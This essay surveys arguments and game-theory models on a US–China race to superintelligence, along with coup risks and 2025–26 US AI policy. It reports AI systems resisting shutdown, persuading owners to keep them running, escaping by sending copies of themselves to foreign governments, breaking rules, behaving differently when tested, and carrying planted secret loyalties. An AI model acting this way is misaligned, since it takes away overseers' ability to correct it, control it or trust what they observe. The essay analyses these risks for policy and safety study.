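In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country has a decisive advantage only if some person or group there stays in control of the AI. Losing control therefore shrinks the prize as well as adding to the harm from racing. People usually expect an overwhelming lead because they think AI will rapidly improve itself, but rapid self-improvement is also a reason to fear that nobody will control the result.

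They also deny that solving alignment would make winning safe. Alignment by itself would remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they consider, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. People could still misuse obedient AI or start a preventive war, and a series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse. Competition could also make people hand over one decision after another to AI until people as a whole lost control, even if each system did exactly what its user asked. A bank that lets AI approve loans in seconds may take customers from a bank where people still check them, and generals and ministers could face similar pressure.

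Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case with made-up payoffs. A supporter of racing might value racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 2 and holding back alone at 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful. A country then does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if the rival races. To recommend restraint, they also need the claims that racing provokes the rival and that cooperation has benefits of its own. They leave open what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

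Rendall and colleagues add that international rivalry could help an AI escape. They cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send copies of itself to foreign governments, along with engineering instructions and a promise of world domination. A government losing the race might accept. People and AI could also face a security dilemma, in which people want to shut the AI down before it becomes too strong and the AI acts first to stop them.

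### From powerful to uncontrolled

An AI system would escape its builders' control only if it could act on its own, pursued something they didn't want and could stop them from correcting it. Power alone does not make a machine hard to control. A hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, but it has no goals and can't resist anyone who wants to dismantle it.

The first condition is likely but not certain. A country could use AI mainly as an adviser, for example by asking it to design interceptors that human engineers would check and build. This would be slower, so a country in a race would be tempted to skip the checks.

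Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect an AI to have the wrong goals. Training rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same good behaviour while the trainers are watching. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so even an AI with harmless-sounding goals might resist being switched off. They accept that none of this is inevitable. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's existence or that it is no threat at all. In a survey of AI researchers that year, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

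As for the third condition, the owner of an AI has advantages over it that an enemy lacks. The owner chooses how to train it, owns the chips it runs on and can study it before connecting it to anything. An AI that could defeat China with America's help might therefore be unable to defeat America. Rendall and colleagues compare people controlling a determined superintelligence to small children controlling an adult, and suggest that the AI could persuade them to leave it running. This is a good reason not to rely on an off switch. But the comparison assumes that the AI wants to thwart its owners, so it isn't evidence that an AI would want to.

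The 2026 evidence about current systems is not reassuring. Rendall and colleagues, citing reports by OpenAI and others, say that AI systems have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. They also say that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. None of these systems is a superintelligence, but if a model behaved well only during tests, it would be harder to know when a stronger one was safe.

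Mateusz points out that an AI could take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to give one country reliable dominance over another. For example, an AI that shut down power grids everywhere would be a disaster for every country without giving any of them an advantage. Someone who no longer believes that winning the race has a prize therefore still has reason to worry about control.

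### Whether a careful leader would solve the problem first

Supporters of racing can accept most of this and reply that control is an engineering problem. Early steam boilers often exploded, and engineers made them safer with better designs and regular inspections. Supporters can also argue that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, a careful leader with time to spare is more likely to keep it under control than a rival in a hurry.

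*Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons why fast AI progress might help safety research. Researchers need powerful models to study, because lessons from weak ones may not apply to them. Powerful AI could also do some of the research itself, and OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

But engineers learned from boilers that had already exploded, and they may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that if racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next. Automated researchers could make up the difference, but a company under pressure has a reason to assign them to capability research instead. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that rapid AGI development is already driving companies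 to cut corners. A race also makes tests less useful, since finding that a system is dangerous helps only if its developers can stop.

The reply assumes that the leader will be the careful one. Skipping safety work saves time, so the least careful competitor may well finish first. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

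Even a careful leader would have solved the problem of control only for its own systems. If China then lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would be in danger too. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to alignment, since no country gains if its rival loses control. They mention that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

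This precedent is encouraging but not very close. A lock doesn't make a bomb more destructive, whereas a better way to make an AI follow orders would also make it a better weapon. A government racing to stay ahead might not want to share such a method.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner proposes that the leading country "cash in" part of its lead on safety, but to do this it would have to know roughly how long the lead was. If its lead may be only four months, the low end of most 2026 estimates, and it wants to stay at least two months ahead, it can pause development for only two months.

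Nobody knows whether two months would be enough. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, two months would produce as much work as 20 months do today, which could achieve a lot. But the systems would also be much more capable than today's, and people would still need time to check what the automated researchers had done.

A pause also gives thieves more time. According to *Against racing to AGI*, people generally believe that AI companies are at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level 5 means being able to stop the best-resourced foreign spies. The companies are very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. If China stole the leading model on the first day of an American pause, it could start improving the model while the Americans were still trying to make it safe.

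It is also unclear who would decide to use the lead for safety. If OpenAI paused development for several months, other American companies would probably overtake it. The United States would still be ahead of China, but the new leading company might not have paused. Only the government, or an agreement among all the leading companies, could use the national lead for safety.

Even a company that intends to spend more on safety may not do it. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without keeping the promise.

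The plan is weakest if the rival is close behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two countries are nearly level. If the leader is further ahead and pauses for fear of a catastrophe, the follower may keep racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a longer lead might provoke a rival that expects to lose into attacking the project, while a rival that still hopes to win must be so close behind that the leader has no time to spare. If the rival had a secure second-strike capability, it would be less likely to attack, but the leader would then have no decisive military advantage to gain.

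### Who inside the country would hold the prize

Even if the winner kept control, the AI would take orders from particular people rather than from a country. A company might own the model, the government might claim authority over it, and a few engineers or officials might have the passwords. The public could influence it only through elections, courts and legislatures, which work slowly.

Amodei's point that autocrats depend on other people also appears in *AI-enabled coups*, a post about a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, and it applies to coup plotters too. Soviet hardliners' attempt to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, whereas AI soldiers might obey such an order.

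In the report itself, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three developments that would make a coup easier:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. A president could then replace reluctant officers with systems that follow his orders.
- Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties. An army might buy a model without knowing that its developer had trained it to side with the company's chief executive in a crisis.
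- A few people could have exclusive access to the AI that is best at designing weapons, planning and hacking.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and says a coup could happen even in an established democracy. A coup need not involve military force. Wiblin (2025) interviews one of the report's co-authors in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, which also covers elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power and private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces.

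Racing could make all this more likely. Several American companies now have models of similar quality, so no single group has exclusive access to the best AI. A national project like the Manhattan Project would put the strongest system in one place. Katzke and Futerman add that it would have to be fast and secret, which would leave little room for public debate or oversight by Congress.

In a reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that plotters might make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to monitor it. If the AI did hand power to the plotters, that would be some evidence that it was aligned, at least with them. The risk of the AI keeping power makes a coup less attractive to a sensible plotter, but it also makes an attempted coup even more dangerous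 for everyone else.

Better alignment can also increase the danger of a coup, because an AI that does whatever its operators want will help them break the law. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But an AI that can refuse its operators is not completely under their control. Somebody also has to choose the principles and decide what happens when the AI and the government disagree about the law.

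Davidson and colleagues also propose more ordinary safeguards. AI developers would enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company could turn all of them against the state.

Katzke and Futerman suspect that no limits would hold against something as powerful as superintelligence, in which case the best a country could hope for would be a benevolent despot. This may be too pessimistic. Democracies have long lived with armies that could overthrow them, partly because they divide command and partly because soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup. If AI replaced the soldiers, dividing command would matter more, and several people or institutions would need the power to stop the system. But foreign spies could target each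 additional person with access, so a government afraid of losing the race would have a reason to keep the group small.

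## What race models say about safety investment

Fear of losing can also lead a government to invest less in safety than it would like. Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most of their race models, a country can go fast or go carefully, and going carefully lowers its chance of winning. Safety investment in these models therefore means giving up time more than money.

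### Three games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they stay silent than if they betray each other.

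In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other hunts it too, but a hunter who pursues the stag alone catches nothing. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both die if neither does.

If two countries are choosing between racing and holding back, each game gives them a different order of preference:

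| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
| Stag hunt | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
| Chicken | Race alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would break an agreement to hold back even if it was sure the other would keep it, so the agreement needs penalties or something that makes winning less valuable. In a stag hunt, as in the security dilemma, each country will hold back if it has good evidence that its rival is doing the same. In chicken, a country gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop, because the rival then has to stop. Trump's promise not to brake would be shrewd in chicken, but in a stag hunt it would give up the best outcome for both countries.

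### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable countries can each race or pause. Pausing here means developing AI as safely as possible, so one country still wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the prize. If *W* is 1, losing is worth nothing, and if *W* is 0, losing is as good as winning. A catastrophe harms each country by an amount *C*.

Each country that races adds an independent 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A country that races alone wins 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the chances are equal. Country A's average results are then:

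| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1 − 0.5*W* | 0.85 − 0.68*W* − 0.15*C* |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.17*W* − 0.15*C* | 0.7225 − 0.36125*W* − 0.2775*C* |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too when *C* is above 2.2*W* − 1. If B races, A does better by pausing when *C* is above 2.5*W* − 1. With the largest possible prize (*W* = 1), the thresholds are 1.2 and 1.5, and the game changes as *C* passes them:

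| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.03 | Stag hunt |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.19 | −0.13 | Pausing is always better |

Between the thresholds, whether a country should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. When *C* is 1.3, it should pause only if it thinks the chance is at least 63 per cent. When *C* is 1.4, a 30 per cent chance is enough.

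Both thresholds depend on the ratio of what a country loses by coming second (*W*) to what it loses in a catastrophe (1 + *C*). Racing is always better if the ratio is above about 45 per cent, and pausing is always better if it is below 40 per cent. A government that thought a catastrophe would kill everyone would presumably put the ratio far below 40 per cent. If it races anyway, it probably thinks the risk is much smaller than 15 per cent. With a risk of 5 per cent for each racer, the thresholds for *C* rise from 1.2 and 1.5 to 5.2 and 5.5.

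A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive:

| Size of the prize (*W*) | Racing is always better if *C* is below | Pausing is always better if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | Never | 0 |

If *C* is 1, for example, two countries that put *W* at 0.95 are in a prisoner's dilemma, while two that put it at 0.75 should pause without needing to trust each other. A country that can copy the winner within months, and whose nuclear weapons still protect it, has good reason to put *W* well below 1. Telling the public that losing would be the end of everything pushes *W* up.

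This example never becomes a game of chicken, because racing is dangerous even when only one country does it. If racing were safe for one country alone but carried a 30 per cent risk when both raced, then with *W* at 1 the game would be chicken whenever *C* was above 0.5. Each country would want to keep racing while the other stopped.

### More rivals and more information

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, if they are just as happy for a rival to win, to 1, if they consider a rival's victory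 as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the same ratio as in the worked example.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *μ* is how widely skill varies. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* at 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams, the chance rises to 75 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both take every precaution and there is no disaster.

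*Racing to the precipice* shows, surprisingly, that information can make the race more dangerous. If every team's skill is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, which is just enough to stop the second team from overtaking. A leader with a rival close behind therefore gives up almost all its precautions. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* at 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

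Information looks more helpful in other models. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as one that shows how to promote cooperation, in this case by changing who knows what. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. These results need not conflict. Knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to hurry, but a country that cannot check whether its rival has slowed down has little reason to slow down itself.

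Armstrong and colleagues' weakest assumption is that the first AI determines the whole outcome. If the second team could finish a few months later and still do well, it would have less reason to skip its precautions.

### RAND's model and the problem of one racer

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose baseline or accelerated development of AGI. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

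(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*,

where *x* is the chance that a careful country still finishes first against one that accelerates. Otherwise they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second (*B*) is worth 2 and *x* is 20 per cent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 2), or 2.4. If *c* is 1.5, each country will accelerate whatever the other does. If the second country can adopt the technology quickly enough to raise *B* to 6, accelerating is worth only 0.3 × (10 − 6), or 1.2, and both countries will go carefully if they trust each other.

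Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Restraint is harder when countries believe that AGI is close. In the first example, accelerating is worth 0.9 after subtracting the cost. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint requires careful development to yield 0.1 more per round until then than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to yield 0.9 more.

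Faster development usually brings in more money, so this condition is hard to meet. The countries can cooperate more easily if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. As long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, cooperation can then hold if both countries earn more when both go carefully than when both accelerate. But the threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

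The weakest assumption in this model is that one racer is as dangerous as two. Under that assumption, a country gains no safety by holding back while its rival accelerates, so mutual acceleration is always a stable outcome. But in the worked example, a second racer raises the risk from 15 to nearly 28 per cent, and a country with enough to lose should pause even if its rival does not.

### When a worse catastrophe doesn't deter

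David Tan goes further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that once a race is under way, the size of the possible catastrophe does not affect whether a country deploys AGI first.

Suppose deploying costs 10, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. Both countries then expect to lose 200 from catastrophe, whichever of them deploys. The leader also expects to gain 80 per cent of the AGI's value, minus the 10 it spent, while the follower gets nothing. Leading is therefore better than following whenever the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects a net gain only if the AGI is worth more than 262.5. The range between the two figures is the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute article also describes. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000, only the upper figure changes, rising to about 2,500.

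Tan also explains why people who are worried about AI might race hardest. If a country thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, it has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to 5 per cent of the loss from a catastrophe. This incentive is 50 if the loss is 1,000 and 500 if it is 10,000. By the same reasoning, a country would wait if it thought its rival was more careful, but few governments are likely to think so.

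Tan assumes the winner takes everything. He suggests a treaty that shares the prize, but in this example the treaty would have to give the follower about 49 per cent to eliminate the suicide region. With a 30 per cent share, the region would still run from about 31 to 375. His conclusion therefore mostly holds even if followers naturally catch up and do quite well.

Tan's more important assumption is that somebody is about to deploy. The leader compares leading only with following, not with both countries waiting, so the cost of catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. The same is true in RAND's model if a country already knows that its rival will accelerate. Tan accepts that the two models differ, and describes RAND's as covering the time before a race begins and his own as covering a race already under way. If he is right, fear of catastrophe can still help two countries agree not to race,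 but it helps much less once one is convinced that the other won't stop.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game with an even worse outcome, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear when the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

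### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds" that two countries can be in, depending on the size of the prize, the severity of a catastrophe, the gap between the countries and how much that gap affects who wins. In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

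They also give each racing country a 15 per cent risk, but only the winner's risk counts, because the race ends when somebody wins. For two equal countries, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Prize (*W*) | Uncertainty | Preemption if *C* is below | Safe Harmony if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

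The 8.9 is much higher than the 1.5 in the worked example, even though a lone racer's chance of winning is almost the same. A country that pauses while its rival races lowers the total risk only from 15 to about 12 per cent, since the rival will probably win. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues admit that in reality the loser might still finish its own system.

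Subversion arises when the race is uneven. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, but the follower will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6.

The model's weakest assumption is that pausing removes all risk and that its only downside is lost speed. However long both countries pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe their uncertainty variable as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it. A real moratorium might delay cures and economic growth for years without making superintelligence completely safe. The worked example has the same bias in favour of pausing.

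Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a catastrophe as more damaging. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are better evidence of what researchers and voters think than of what a president would do if he thought his country was about to lose the race.

### Gan's model of competing laboratories

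Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. Gan instead models three companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time but also means living with dangerous systems for longer.

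| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No commercial prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

All the figures in the first row are assumptions, and only the other rows are results. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the reward for arriving early so that companies would race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent.

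In the model, each company goes faster than all three would choose together because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and wants to take the prize from the others. Gan measures both effects by how much danger another month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. Under a common rule, this threshold is 0.25 per cent a month, which just offsets the loss from waiting. For a racing company it is about 8.3 per cent, of which 7.5 comes from the prize. The prize's share is this large mostly because of the assumption that companies would choose to race so fast. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the prize explains, on average, less than half of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule.

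Requiring companies to spend more on safety helps less than one might expect, because they use part of the extra safety to go faster. If every company has to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the companies put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it audits safety without limiting speed.

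One company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. If it cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. That chance rises with the number of competitors, from 53 per cent with two companies to 81 per cent with four or five.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would make the shared danger worse by contributing more. But the result leaves out foreign companies, which could read the research too. (Gan studies restraint between countries in a separate paper.)

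The common rule in the table is hard to imagine in practice. Companies would have to stop nearly all capability research and spend almost six years on a step they could have finished in 18 months. The version with a 12-month limit is more realistic, but it still leaves nearly an even chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, but many people would expect the greatest danger to begin then.

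### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in 172 pairs, and each player chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

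The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, list the smaller payoffs for each round. Together, these rules give the following average results in a nine-round game, if both players stick to one choice throughout:

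| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, this is a stag hunt. The real game gave players more temptation to choose Unsafe, because they could also do so just once. Against someone who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice was enough to win and was worth about 99 even at the highest level of risk.

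Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. They also measured people's general willingness to take risks, which did not predict how often those people chose Unsafe.

In comparisons they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and that those who began with Unsafe tended to keep choosing it. Being behind also seemed to make people less careful, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, the effect of race position after both players had chosen Safe was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when players' first choices were left out (*p* = 0.113). These results need to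 be replicated before anyone relies on them.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant was competing. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe in the AI race that worries most of the modellers would hurt everyone. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason racing might be worse for the world than for the winner.

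### Language models playing the race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. Among the models, the figure ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

Each model behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people's games covered all eleven. Claude Opus 5's games fell into only two, both of which began with the two players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 per cent was almost the same as people's, but more than half of its games fit none of the eleven patterns.

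These figures are poor evidence of how an AI adviser would handle a real race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the game only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q could change its choices, depending on which letter stood for which word. The newer models may interpret the game more accurately, but that test did not include them.

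## What race framing has done to safety rules and safety work

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Politicians who thought they were in a race would have less patience for slow debate about how to make AI safe. Other countries might hear the talk, conclude that they had to compete, and start a real race.

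People have since blamed the race between nations for weaker laws, companies' broken promises and a shortage of money and staff for safety work. All three claims are hard to prove because AI companies also compete with one another for customers. When a San Francisco company skimps on testing, it can be difficult to tell whether it is trying to beat China or another San Francisco company.

A federal law applies to every American company, so unlike one company's promise, it gives none of them much advantage over the others. Someone who says such a law will make America lose is therefore worried about foreign competitors or opposes the law for other reasons. A company that won't slow down alone may also fear foreign competitors, but its closest competitors are usually American.

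### What Washington repealed

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. A few days later Trump told officials to change any policies that might hold back AI development. Arbel and Tokson see the idea of a race with China as central to this deregulation.

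Trump had other reasons to cancel Biden's order. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans had already promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The passage doesn't mention China, and a Republican president would probably have cancelled the order even if China had no AI industry. Biden's reporting rules hadn't stopped anyone from releasing a model, so the government mainly lost the information that companies had been required to report.

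The clearest case of race thinking overriding caution comes from the US military. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to build AI into many of its systems, and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also said that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". Competition for customers can't explain this, because the Pentagon buys AI and doesn't sell it.

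He could be right about some systems, since an imperfect program for spotting incoming drones may save soldiers who would die waiting for a better one. The same reasoning is much more dangerous for a system that chooses targets or advises on escalation. His statement is good evidence of what the Pentagon's leadership wants, but it doesn't show which tests, if any, the armed forces have skipped as a result.

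### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters relied heavily on the argument that the US was competing with China. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

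The argument failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. But senators had heard for weeks that state laws would help China, and they still let the states keep them.

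Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". None of these measures was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

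States kept legislating in the meantime. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many of these laws deal with matters like deepfakes, but California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

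In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Rivalry with China may have motivated the federal lawsuit, but Colorado businesses had complained about the original law from the start, and the state had already postponed it in 2025.

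The industry has an ordinary commercial reason to want fewer state laws, whatever China does. CCIA's chief economist, using the group's own assumptions, estimates that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate at which the group's head, Matt Schruers, complained about conflicting rules and the cost to small businesses. Both complaints would apply even if the United States were the only country with AI. Companies may mention China to politicians because it sounds better than asking for lower costs.

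The proposals in Congress became milder during 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan to override state laws for three years instead of ten. In July, the two House members behind that plan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. It would stop states from adding their own rules for those developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of the two, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding only weaker state laws and letting stricter ones stand.

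Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so Trahan may be able to advance this version without her Republican co-author. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen members of both parties have joined a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Politicians in both parties also oppose a broad override. Governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve their authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the panel Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

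The race argument has not stopped states from passing AI laws. It is more likely to have delayed a federal law, since Speaker Johnson cited China as his reason for resisting one. But Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and China is not the usual explanation for that, so a federal AI law may have stalled for other reasons too. The EU's delay to its AI Act also had mixed causes.

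### A voluntary Accord

Trump turned down a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). Just over two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The Accord is one page long. Each company promises four things:

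- internal controls that monitor its models, including for dangerous biological and cyber skills, and keep them out of computer systems they shouldn't enter;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to review the results.

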